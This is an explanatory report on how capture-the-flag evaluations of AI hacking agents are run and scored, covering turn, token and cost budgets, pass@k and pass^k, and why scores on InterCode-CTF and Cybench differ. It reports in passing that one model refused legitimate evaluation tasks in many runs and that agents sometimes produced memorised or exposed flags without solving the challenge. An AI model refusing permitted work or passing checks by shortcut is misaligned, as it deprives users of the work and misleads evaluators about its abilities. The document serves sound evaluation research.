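# How to run and report capture-the-flag evaluations of AI agents: budgets, pass@k and comparability

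## What a CTF evaluation measures, and how pass@k is calculated

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security contest. The organisers hide short secret strings, called flags, in programs, websites or files that they have deliberately made vulnerable, and players score points by finding the flags. The first widely recognised contest took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. Universities, companies and military academies now also use CTFs for teaching and recruitment. In recent years, researchers have also given CTF challenges to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands on a computer. AI developers and government institutes treat the results as evidence of how well a model can hack.

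The result is usually the percentage of challenges that the agent solved. The evaluator decides how long the agent may work on each challenge, how many times it may start again, which tools it has and what counts as a solution. Changing any of these can change the score substantially, even when the model is the same.

### Jeopardy challenges and the automatic check

CTFs come in two main formats. In an attack-defence contest, each team keeps its own servers running and patched while trying to break into its rivals' servers. A jeopardy contest consists of stand-alone challenges, each worth points. Benchmarks for AI agents mostly use jeopardy challenges because an evaluator can run each one separately and restart it from the same state as often as money allows.

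*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 challenges from professional-level contests, uses six categories that are common in CTFs. Cryptography challenges typically involve recovering a secret from a flawed cipher. Web security challenges involve faults in websites. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and forensics means recovering information from material such as disk images or recorded network traffic. Exploitation, which players call "pwn", involves taking control of a faulty program. The miscellaneous category covers everything else.

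A benchmark's mix of categories affects an agent's total score. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) contains 200 challenges from seven years of New York University's contests. It has fewer challenges in forensics and web security than in the other four categories, so being weak at web challenges lowers an agent's total only a little. It also has no incident response challenges, in which players investigate a simulated break-in, partly because these are harder to validate.

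CTFs appeal to evaluators largely because flags are easy to check. A short program compares the agent's answer with the stored string and returns a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes checks of this type as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but notes that they reject valid answers in an unexpected form. This drawback hardly applies to CTFs, because a flag has only one correct spelling. The evaluator also doesn't have to foresee every way of solving the challenge, since any method that produces the right string passes.

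Grading is much harder without a flag to check. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gave ten agents partial credit on ten challenges, based on the checkpoints they reached. One language model summarised each run and another judged the summary. The researchers compared these judgements with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.33 to 0.71, depending on which models did the summarising and judging. The best agent completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. This figure is more informative than a column of zeros would have been, but its accuracy depends on the judge.

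In 2023, *Language Agents as Hackers* introduced InterCode-CTF, an early set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges for language models. Agents at that time had rudimentary security knowledge and could not carry out multi-step tasks without further help.

### One run, from prompt to stop

A run is one attempt at one challenge, starting from a fresh copy of its environment. Other names for it in papers and software are trial, rollout, epoch and attempt.

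A Cybench run begins with a prompt that states the goal, lists the starter files and gives the address of any server the agent has to attack. The agent works in an isolated Linux system with security tools installed. Cybench divides each turn into three steps, called act, execute and update. First, the model reads its memory, which initially contains only the prompt, and writes a response containing an action, normally a shell command. The framework then executes the command, which may change the environment, and returns an observation such as the contents of a file or an error message. Finally, the response and the observation go into the memory. The turns continue until the agent submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of turns.

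Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a similar loop, described in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*. The model keeps calling tools until it calls a "submit" tool. If it writes a message without calling a tool, the scaffold (the software around the model) sends a standard instruction to continue or submit. A run can also end when the conversation fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Evaluators can avoid this with compaction, where the scaffold cuts old material or replaces it with a summary.

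Small differences in these rules can change a result. Cybench counts a challenge as solved when the flag appears in an observation, even if the agent never submits it. The example CTF evaluation in UK AISI's *Tutorial* checks for the flag in the agent's submitted answer. An agent that prints the flag on its last permitted turn therefore passes under Cybench's rule but would normally fail under the *Tutorial*'s.

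A model can fail a run even when it has the skill to solve the challenge. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 private CTF challenges. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its runs, so its solve rate did not measure whether it could have solved those challenges. Three others tended to give up after a first try and ask the user for help, although there was no user. The flag check scores all of these failures as zero, the same as runs where the model tried properly but lacked the skill.

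### Four kinds of budget

A stuck agent can keep running indefinitely, so evaluators set a budget. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect can limit a run by turns, tokens, time or cost. A run that reaches its limit ends early, and the scorer still grades it, nearly always as incorrect. Runs given the same limit on one of these measures can still differ in the others.

A turn limit caps how many times the model can act, but not how much it does in each turn. The model may reason briefly or at length, and may run a single command or a long script that does the work of fifty. One agent can therefore use many times more tokens, at many times the cost, and take many times longer than another with the same 30 turns. Inspect also offers a message limit, which is easy to confuse with a turn limit. One turn usually produces at least two messages, the model's own and the output of the tool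 it called, so a cap of 30 messages allows about 14 turns. If the scaffold deletes old messages to save space, the count may stay below the cap, and the limit will never stop the run.

A token limit caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. The number of turns this allows depends on how much text the agent and its tools produce. By default, Inspect counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and the model normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the total grows faster than the conversation does. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens on turn one, 2,000 on turn two and so on. It reaches a limit of 2.5 million after about 70 turns, when the conversation is only 70,000 tokens long. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the same limit lasts for about 100 turns. An evaluator can also choose to count only output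 tokens, or to count input tokens at a reduced weight, which changes how many turns a limit of, say, 500,000 tokens allows.

Human contestants compete under a clock-time limit. When an agent has the same kind of limit, how much work it can do depends on the model's speed, the machine that runs the commands and the load on the provider's servers, so it can fail a challenge because the service was slow. Inspect has a separate limit on working time, which excludes most waiting, such as the pause after a provider rejects a request. UK AISI warns that working time can be undercounted and advises evaluators to set an ordinary time limit as well.

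A cost limit is the natural choice for measuring what an agent can do for a given amount of money. It holds spending constant, so the number of tokens available depends on the model's prices. In the example price table in Inspect's documentation, a million output tokens cost $0.50 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $10 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. If output were the only expense, $2 would buy 4 million tokens from Luna and 200,000 from Sonnet. Providers charge less for input tokens cached from an earlier turn, so a scaffold that uses caching well gets more work out of the same limit.

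*SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark in which agents prove that Rust programs are correct, shows how much this can matter. Each attempt had a budget of $5. Sol mostly ran out of money, while Luna, whose input tokens cost about 18 times less, often stopped on its own. On the 44 levels where a Sol attempt had exhausted the budget, Luna worked for a median of 79 minutes, spent $0.73 and solved 16, including 6 that no Sol attempt had solved. Overall, Luna came close to Sol. The gap might well have been wider if both models had been given the same number of tokens. Both comparisons would have been fair, but they measure different things. A ranking based on equal spending also goes out of date when a provider changes its prices, even if the models stay the same.

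### Submissions and runs

The word "attempt" is ambiguous. Some papers use it for a run, and some software uses it for a submission, which is one flag that the agent hands in for checking. Inspect's ReAct agent has an "attempts" setting, which defaults to 1. At 3, the agent can submit up to three flags during a single run, and after a wrong one it learns that the answer was incorrect and carries on. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made CTF evaluation for the same software, has separate defaults of 3 incorrect submissions and 50 messages. The shortened version in the tutorial also uses 3 incorrect submissions but lowers the number of messages to 30.

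Three submissions within a run share one memory, one environment and one budget. After a rejection, the agent still has its notes and files, and it knows one string to rule out. In three separate runs, the agent starts each time with an empty memory, a fresh environment and the full budget. A score from one run per challenge with three submissions allowed is therefore a pass@1 score, though a more lenient one than if only a single submission were allowed.

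Flags are too long to guess, so extra submissions seldom help by luck, but they do help when the agent finds something that only looks like the flag. In one Cybench challenge, the files given to the agent contain a dummy flag, and the real one is on the server. An agent that submits the dummy fails the run if only one submission is allowed, but if several are allowed, it learns from the rejection that it should keep looking.

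Even the software's developers can confuse the two settings. According to its changelog, Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* used each challenge's turn limit as the agent's submission limit until a correction on 1 May 2026. Anyone comparing 3CB scores from before and after that date needs to know which version produced them.

The 71-challenge study by UK AISI was at the lenient end, with no limit on submissions. Each model had ten runs per challenge, and a run ended when the model submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. One model called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 runs, about 85 times per run. Most of these submissions were refusals rather than guesses, because the model kept refusing and typed its refusals into the tool. The formulas below use the number of runs per challenge, which was ten regardless of how many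 times the model submitted.

### The formulas

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translates pseudocode into C++. They reported its "success rate at B", the share of problems for which it produced an accepted program within B trials. A trial was one compilation and one execution on the test cases. They counted trials rather than seconds so that a faster computer would not improve the score. With 100 trials, their best method solved 44.7% of the problems, against about 25% for the first translation alone. The trials were steps in a single search, and the better methods used compiler errors to decide what to try next, so B was more like a limit on submissions than a number of independent runs.

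Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit pass@k to Kulal's group and gave it the form now in general use. They were testing Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and each attempt was an independent sample from the model. The obvious procedure is to draw k samples per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them works. The trouble is that the result can vary a lot from one set of k samples to the next. They therefore drew more samples than they needed, n = 200 for values of k up to 100, counted the number c that worked, and calculated

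pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero if b is larger than a.

The formula gives the chance that k runs picked at random from the n recorded runs include at least one success. There are C(n, k) possible picks. If c of the n runs succeeded, C(n−c, k) of those picks contain only failures. The chance of picking only failures is therefore C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), and the chance of picking at least one success is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

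Suppose an agent attempts a challenge 10 times and solves it twice. For k = 1, there are 10 ways to pick one run, and 8 of them give a failure, so pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased answer, which is too low on average. If an agent succeeds in 2 of ten runs, this method gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That would be right if the agent's true success rate were 20%, but 20% is only an estimate from ten runs. For an agent whose true rate is 20%, the true pass@5 is 67%. Over many repetitions of a ten-run experiment, this method averages only 59%, while the formula with C averages exactly 67%. In a single experiment, the formula with C gives 78% for 2 successes,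 which is too high for this agent, and 50% for 1 success or 0% for none, which are too low. Ten runs on one challenge leave a large sampling error whichever expression is used.

The counterpart for reliability is pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed for agents that deal with customers. It is the chance that all of k runs succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

again averaged over the tasks. The lottery is the same, and C(c, k) counts the picks that consist only of successes. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 1/45, about 2%, and pass^5 is zero because nobody can pick five successes out of two. For k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, so pass^1 and pass@1 are the same number.

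UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the ways Inspect can combine repeated runs into one score, including both formulas. For the challenge with 2 successes in 10 runs, the default, a plain average, gives 0.2, and pass@5 gives 0.78. The maximum over all runs gives 1. The "at least 2" setting also gives 1, because any two successes are enough, which makes it much easier to satisfy than pass^2. All of these are correct summaries of the same ten runs, so a report has to give both the number of runs and the method used to combine them.

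### Two agents with the same pass@1

Averaging over challenges hides another difference. Agent A always solves half of the challenges in a benchmark and never solves the rest. Agent B solves every challenge half of the time. Their true scores are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |

More runs make no difference for agent A, because it succeeds on every run of half the challenges and fails on every run of the other half. Agent B has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of failing a given challenge five times in a row, so it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row is also about 3%.

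A benchmark's pass@5 therefore can't be calculated from its average pass@1. The formula 1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ gives 97% for both agents, which is correct for B but nearly double the actual pass@5 for A. The calculation has to use the results for each challenge separately. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time, and adds that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That pattern fits an agent like B, but in a benchmark with some impossible challenges and some trivial ones, both curves level off well short of those extremes.

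Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on retail customer service tasks, where it succeeded in about 61% of single runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so much of its success must have come from tasks it almost always got right. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both pass@k and pass^k for newer models. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312. It succeeded at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15, so its outcome varied between runs on 11. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed every run, and both scores were zero.

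Repeated scores of zero can also result from a faulty task. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model never solves a task in many runs, for example 100, the task is more often broken than too hard. Cybench includes a working solution script with every challenge to show that it can be solved.

### When the best of k runs is a fair score

Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with discovery and pass^k with reliability. Pass@1 measures how often a single run succeeds. Pass@k is useful when someone can try repeatedly and needs only one success, and pass^k is useful when every run must succeed.

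Some engineers think pass@k is badly overused. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls it "exponentially forgiving". A 20-sided die has a 5% chance of showing any chosen number, so its pass@k is 72% at k = 25 and 99.4% at k = 100, even though the chance on each roll is still 5%. A person who asks an agent for help ten times and gets one good answer is not impressed. Brooker allows exceptions for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop, where cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts but the chance of success improves much more.

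Hacking fits the exception better than customer service does. An attacker may need to get in only once, and can usually tell when a break-in has worked. The fit is imperfect, because failed attempts on a real network may alert the defenders, while a failed CTF run only uses compute. Pass@k is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker might find with a given model. It is a much weaker measure of whether a security team could rely on the same model every day.

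The best of k runs is useful only to someone who can tell which run it was. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests pick the best sample. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to select a working one, it solved 77.5%. Without the tests, choosing the sample with the highest model confidence solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated sampling was lost.

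CTFs provide that signal through the flag check, which is a large part of the reason pass@k is common in this field. The check confirms that the agent has the right string, but not how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that an agent may carry out the intended attack, recall a published solution, or find a flag that was left exposed, and that the usual score counts all of these as one solve. Pass@k makes the problem worse because a single shortcut in k runs is enough for the challenge to count as solved.

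Settings that suit one value of k may not suit another. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. If an evaluator tunes an agent for a high pass@k, the pass@1 from the same runs may understate what the agent can do in a single run.

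Finally, k multiplies the budget. In the study of 71 challenges, the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the challenges at least once in ten runs. Each run was limited to 2.5 million tokens, so the 55% reflects a budget of up to 25 million tokens per challenge. Another model's score from one run of 2.5 million tokens is not directly comparable, because the budgets are unequal. Cost also limits k, and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* stopped at three runs per challenge for that reason.

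Running an agent k times uses at most k times the budget of one run, and often less if the evaluator stops at the first flag. With five runs available, agent B would need 1.9 runs per challenge on average. Agent A would need 3, because it uses all five on every challenge it cannot solve. Five separate runs also differ from one run that is five times as long. Separate runs let the agent start over after a wrong approach, while a long run lets it build on what it has already found. Pass@5 with 2.5 million tokens per run and pass@1 with 12.5 million can therefore give very different scores, even though both allow the same total number of tokens.

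## InterCode-CTF: how one benchmark produced scores from 29% to 95%

Between October 2023 and December 2024, four research groups published scores of 40%, 29%, 72% and 95% on InterCode-CTF. They tested different models, but they also gave their agents different software, allowed different numbers of attempts and left out different challenges. Palisade Research, which scored highest, concluded that earlier studies had missed much of what the models could already do. Its paper has enough detail to check how far that is true.

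### A hundred challenges for high-school students

The challenges come from picoCTF, a large security competition for high-school students. According to *Language Agents as Hackers*, two members of the team assembled all 100 in six hours. They solved each challenge on the picoCTF website, copied its files into an isolated Linux environment and solved it again there to confirm that an agent could do the same. A challenge took them 3.5 minutes on average, and the hard ones took up to 15 minutes.

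A third of the set (33 challenges) tests general skills, such as searching files. Another 27 involve reverse engineering, 19 cryptography and 15 forensics. The set has only four binary exploitation challenges and two web challenges, partly because the environment had no browser.

The team gave GPT-4 ten turns per challenge. In each turn it could run a command or submit a flag, and it could continue after a wrong flag. It solved 40 of the 100 challenges, in 3.9 turns on average, and none after the fourth turn. The team took this as a sign that GPT-4 was bad at changing its approach, since it tended to repeat failed commands with small adjustments.

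Two details in the paper's appendix make the score of 40 harder to interpret. The prompt contained three worked examples, and the one printed in the paper is a benchmark challenge, including its flag. The appendix also presents that challenge as one that GPT-4 solved. Another solved challenge required a connection to a live picoCTF server, so repeating the experiment depends on that server still running.

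### The four scores

A year later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported Palisade's 95% and compared it with three earlier results.

| Study | Model | Scaffold | Turns | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Agents as Hackers*, October 2023 | GPT-4 | Short prompt, Bash and Python | 10 | 1 | 40/100 (40%) |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | Bash shell | – | – | 24/81 (30%) |
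| EnIGMA, September 2024 | – | Tools for interactive programs | Spending cap | 1 | 72/100 (72%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | ReAct&Plan | 30 | 5 | 81/85 (95%) |

The dashes mark settings missing from Turtayev and colleagues' comparison, which lists only the systems and their scores. The single attempt for EnIGMA comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which lists EnIGMA among the studies that did not use repeated attempts. DeepMind's 24 out of 81 is 29.6%, which Turtayev and colleagues report as 29% because they drop the decimals instead of rounding.

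Palisade's scaffold is fairly simple. In ReAct, the model writes down a thought before it chooses each command. ReAct&Plan adds one planning step shortly before turn 12, for which the team used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Turtayev and colleagues deliberately left out the special tools for interactive programs that EnIGMA had.

### Which challenges count

Palisade removed 15 challenges. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, and two needed a model that could process images. The last depended on website metadata that had changed and no longer matched the stored flag. It makes sense to leave out challenges that an agent cannot solve, but the original study and EnIGMA had calculated their scores out of 100. Palisade's 81 solved challenges are 95% of the remaining 85 and 81% of the original 100.

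The 23-point lead over EnIGMA therefore compares percentages from two different sets of challenges. EnIGMA solved 72 challenges, which may include some of the 15 that Palisade removed. On the remaining 85, EnIGMA's score would be 85% (72 solved) if it solved none of the removed challenges and 67% (57 solved) if it solved all of them. Palisade's lead on those 85 is therefore between 11 and 28 points. The lower end is more likely if most of the 15 were already broken when the EnIGMA team ran them.

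Removing challenges also changed the mix of categories. Only one of the four binary exploitation challenges remained, so Palisade's 100% in that category, which the paper describes as saturated, is based on a single challenge.

It is unclear how many challenges DeepMind excluded. According to Inspect Evals, DeepMind's paper mentions 19 exclusions in the main text, which fits the denominator of 81, but lists 26 in the appendix, which would leave 74. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade report that DeepMind excluded 22, leaving 78. Inspect Evals' own version also has 78 challenges, but not the same 78. It leaves out challenges 1, 7 and 14, which DeepMind kept according to Palisade, and includes 55, 56 and 59, which Palisade dropped as unsolvable.

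The 81 in DeepMind's headline figure may come from excluding only the challenges that need the internet. Exactly 19 such challenges appear on both DeepMind's list and Inspect Evals' list. The comparison with Palisade barely changes whichever count is right, because 24 solved challenges are 30% of 81, 31% of 78 and 32% of 74.

### One attempt against ten

Before improving the scaffold, Turtayev and colleagues ran a close copy of the original experiment. The agent had ten turns and could see only its last five commands, with each output cut to 500 characters. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 challenges in one attempt. The original study had also reported 40 solves with GPT-4, but out of 100 challenges, so the same count appears as 40% in one paper and 47% in the other.

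They then allowed up to ten attempts per challenge, each a separate run:

| Model | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40/85 (47%) | 53/85 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | 26/85 (31%) | 43/85 (51%) |
| o1-preview | 49/85 (58%) | not run, because of cost |

The models and the scaffold were the same across the columns, but GPT-4o solved 17 more challenges and GPT-4 solved 13 more. With a single attempt each, o1-preview clearly outscored GPT-4, but comparing GPT-4's ten-attempt score with o1-preview's only score would have put GPT-4 ahead.

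The right-hand column is a valid pass@10, but it is noisy because there are no spare runs to average over. Wei and colleagues reduced this noise by running an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 12 times on each challenge and using the standard formula to estimate pass@k for k from 1 to 10. They also varied the turn limit from 10 to 30. More attempts and more turns both raised the score on InterCode-CTF, with diminishing returns. Because the model stayed the same, these gains can only have come from the larger budget.

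They used yet another denominator. They judged 10 challenges unsolvable, whereas Palisade had removed 15, and split the remaining 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing.

### What the ablation measured

Palisade next improved the scaffold. The agent could now see its full history, with up to 3,500 characters of each output. The team installed the security software that the model had tried to use in earlier runs. They also switched on GPT-4o's structured output feature, which prevents many malformed commands by making the model reply in a fixed format. Finally, they raised the turn limit, because agents often found a flag on their last turns and had no turn left to submit it. Cybench does not require a submission, so those runs would have counted as solved under its rule.

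To find out which changes mattered, they started from the best configuration and altered one setting at a time. Every version still had five attempts.

| Change | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
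| Original command parsing, no structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Using the smaller model reduced the number of challenges solved by ten, more than any other change. Command parsing had the second-largest effect, though it is a formatting issue that has little to do with hacking skill. Most of the other differences are two to four challenges. Some of these could be due to chance, since Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent could solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next with identical settings.

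Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 seems to do surprisingly little harm, but the agent has five attempts at each challenge, so it can start again when it runs out of turns and use up to 50 in total. The loss might well be larger with only one attempt. The ten-turn version may also have run without a plan, since the planning step normally comes just before turn 12.

The table includes no version without ReAct, which Turtayev and colleagues call their most significant improvement, and no version with fewer attempts. ReAct does not always help. In *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the software framework the benchmark is built on, it raised GPT-3.5's success on database queries from 47% to 59% but lowered it on Bash tasks from 47% to 21%. The stopping rules also differed in that comparison. The ReAct agent decided when it had finished, while the simpler method it was compared with continued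 until the task was solved or ten turns had passed.

### Nine flags without solving anything

The jump in scores led Turtayev and colleagues to suspect contamination. The challenges and their solutions had been public for years, and an agent based on GPT-3.5 sometimes produced flags from unrelated challenges when it was stuck. In one run on challenge 16, the agent visited a website address from challenge 54 and returned that challenge's flag.

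As a test, the team told the agent to submit flags without solving the challenges and gave it 12 turns for each. It submitted nine correct flags. Seven took one or two turns, which the team saw as a sign that those challenges were simple. Two of the nine, challenges 5 and 90, are identical, so the agent produced flags for eight different challenges.

The team could not confirm that the whole benchmark was in the training data, but thought part of it probably was. They suggested this might explain why GPT models started from a higher baseline than Gemini models. They still believed the improvement from better scaffolding was genuine.

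Removing all nine challenges would hardly change the headline result, since at least 72 of the remaining 76 would still be solved, again 95%. However, the test could detect only flags the model could reproduce, so it would miss a model that remembers how a published solution works but not the flag itself. Such a model would still have an advantage in a normal run. Later audits therefore look at how the agent arrived at each flag.

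### Did the earlier studies under-elicit their models?

There is strong evidence that testing GPT-4o with a plain scaffold greatly understates its ability. With the ten-turn scaffold and ten attempts, it solved 43 challenges. On the same task set, it solved 79 with only five attempts in the ablation where it also wrote the plan, so that no other model was involved.

The ablation accounts for part of this gain. The agent solves 8 fewer challenges with the original parsing, 4 fewer with a ten-turn limit, and 3 fewer in each of three other tests: with the shorter timeout, without the added software and without the plan. These losses total 21. If they added up, an agent with all five changes reversed would still solve 60 challenges, 17 more than plain GPT-4o did with ten attempts. ReAct and the longer history presumably account for much of the remaining gain, along with combined effects that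 testing one setting at a time cannot reveal.

The 81 may somewhat overstate the agent's general hacking ability, because Palisade spent several weeks improving the agent by reading its logs on the same challenges they used for the final score. They added software that the model had tried to use on those challenges, and tried another search method specifically to solve the remaining ones. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by using 54 development challenges to improve their agent and reporting results on the other 36. Their agent still improved by more than 40% relative to its baseline, using eight hours of computing on a high-end GPU.

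The claim is much harder to support for DeepMind's result. Palisade never ran Gemini 1.0, so the gap between 24 and 81 reflects differences in model, scaffold, budget and number of attempts. GPT-4o solved 31% in a single attempt with the plain scaffold, almost the same as Gemini's 30%, and later reached 95%. This suggests that Gemini 1.0 might have had similar room to improve, but it might also have been a weaker model. Inspect Evals could not reproduce the original result because Google had withdrawn the model.

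The comparison with EnIGMA is also confounded, because Palisade allowed five attempts and EnIGMA allowed one, under a spending cap. An early ReAct version of Palisade's agent, limited to ten turns, solved 83%, or about 71 of the 85 challenges. Its description doesn't give the number of attempts. If it was one, the result falls within the 57 to 72 that EnIGMA could have solved on the same 85. Palisade showed that a simple scaffold can do very well without interactive tools, but finding out whether it beats EnIGMA's would take a test with the same model, challenges and number of attempts.

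### Scores since 2025

All four scores are now out of date. By May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported 75 out of 76 on its "easy" set of challenges, which a later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), identifies as InterCode-CTF. Google made between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its complexity, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The technical report called the benchmark largely saturated because scores had hardly moved between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. That November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said the company had retired InterCode-CTF and its other older cyber evaluations because they added little to a newer set of harder challenges.

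The newest Inspect Evals figures are from February 2026. With one run per challenge and up to three submissions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of the 78 challenges in the Inspect Evals set, and GPT-5.1 solved 90%. This three-challenge difference is too small to show that one model is better, given standard errors of about three percentage points on each score. Gemini 3 Pro has no score because many of its runs were unfinished after 40 minutes. A perfect score may not be possible, since the set includes challenge 59, whose stored flag Palisade had found to be out of date.

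Scores can still fall well below Palisade's. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, six much newer models recovered the flag in a median of 79% of their InterCode-CTF runs, with one attempt per challenge and a $3 cap. This result would look like a decline since 2024 to a reader who didn't know the settings.

The benchmark is still useful for weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small language models that can run on local hardware. Its agents can run commands and submit flags, and after a wrong submission they can try again or give up.

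## Cybench: a 15-turn limit, one attempt and partial credit

With a good scaffold, a 2024 model could get close to a perfect score on InterCode-CTF. Cybench, which a Stanford team released in August 2024, is much harder. Its 40 challenges come from contests for professionals, and the hardest took the first human team to solve it more than a day. Models of the time couldn't solve most of the challenges, so the Stanford team also split each one into smaller questions for which an agent could earn partial credit. Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic solve nearly all of the full challenges, but researchers still use the smaller questions, and newer benchmarks have adopted partial credit.

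### Forty challenges and their first solve times

The 40 challenges come from four competitions whose organisers published them between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues picked recent contests to limit contamination, and favoured those with working challenges and detailed solutions. Cryptography accounts for 16 of the challenges, while only 2 involve exploitation.

Cybench rates a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a factor of 747. Cybench derives them from contest records, using a different method for each competition. Many contests instead rate difficulty in points, which the organisers assign before anyone has tried the challenge.

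| Competition | Challenges | Teams | Basis of the first solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that finished every challenge, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the contest |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Manual announcements by the organisers |

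These times are only roughly comparable. Someone outside the eight HackTheBox teams may have solved a challenge earlier, so those estimates can be too long. When times are measured from the start of the contest, a challenge that strong teams left until later looks harder than it is. The first solve among 4,493 teams will also tend to come sooner than the first among 831, even on equally difficult challenges.

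The weakest estimate of first solve time is for MOTP, an HKCert challenge featuring a website protected by several one-time passwords. The organisers announced its first solves 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest. They had released a second batch of challenges after 4 hours without listing its contents. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in this batch because the organisers had labelled the challenge "easy", so they set its first solve time at 52 minutes. If MOTP had been available from the start, the time would be more than five times as long.

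### The original settings

In the original scaffold, structured bash, the model fills in five fields each turn: a reflection on the last output, a plan, a thought, a log of its past commands, and an action, which is either a command to run or an answer to submit. An agent can work through a challenge in one of two modes.

| Setting | Unguided mode | Subtask mode |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 15 per challenge | 5 per subtask |
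| Submissions | 1 | 1 per subtask |
| Runs per challenge | 1 | 1 |
| Input limit | 6,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| Output limit | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Memory | First prompt and last three turns | First prompt and last three turns |

The token limits apply to each call to the model, so a full unguided run uses at most 120,000 tokens. That is about a twentieth of the 2.5 million that UK AISI allowed per run in its study of 71 challenges. The agent's memory is also limited. If a command on turn 2 reveals a password, that output is no longer in the prompt by turn 6, and the agent has the password only if it copied the password into a later response.

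Zhang and colleagues limited every model to 2,000 output tokens per turn except OpenAI's o1-preview, which got 32,768 because it often returned an empty response at the lower limit. The model reasons at length before it writes a visible answer, and it presumably used up the 2,000 tokens on reasoning. Its score under that limit would have reflected little besides the limit itself. Still, o1-preview could produce about 16 times as many tokens per turn as the other models, and a comparison of the scores should mention this.

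### Three scores for one challenge

In subtask mode, the agent answers a series of questions that lead up to the flag. MOTP has five. The agent first names the file that contains the login details, then the file that contains the flaw that lets an attacker bypass the one-time passwords. It then answers two questions about the details of that flaw and, last, gives the flag. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the other four right.

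Cybench turns such results into three metrics:

- **Unguided performance** comes from a separate run without the questions. It is 1 if the agent gets the flag and 0 otherwise.
- **Subtask-guided performance** counts only the last question, the flag. GPT-4o scores 1 on MOTP.
- **Subtask performance** is the share of questions answered correctly. GPT-4o scores 4/5.

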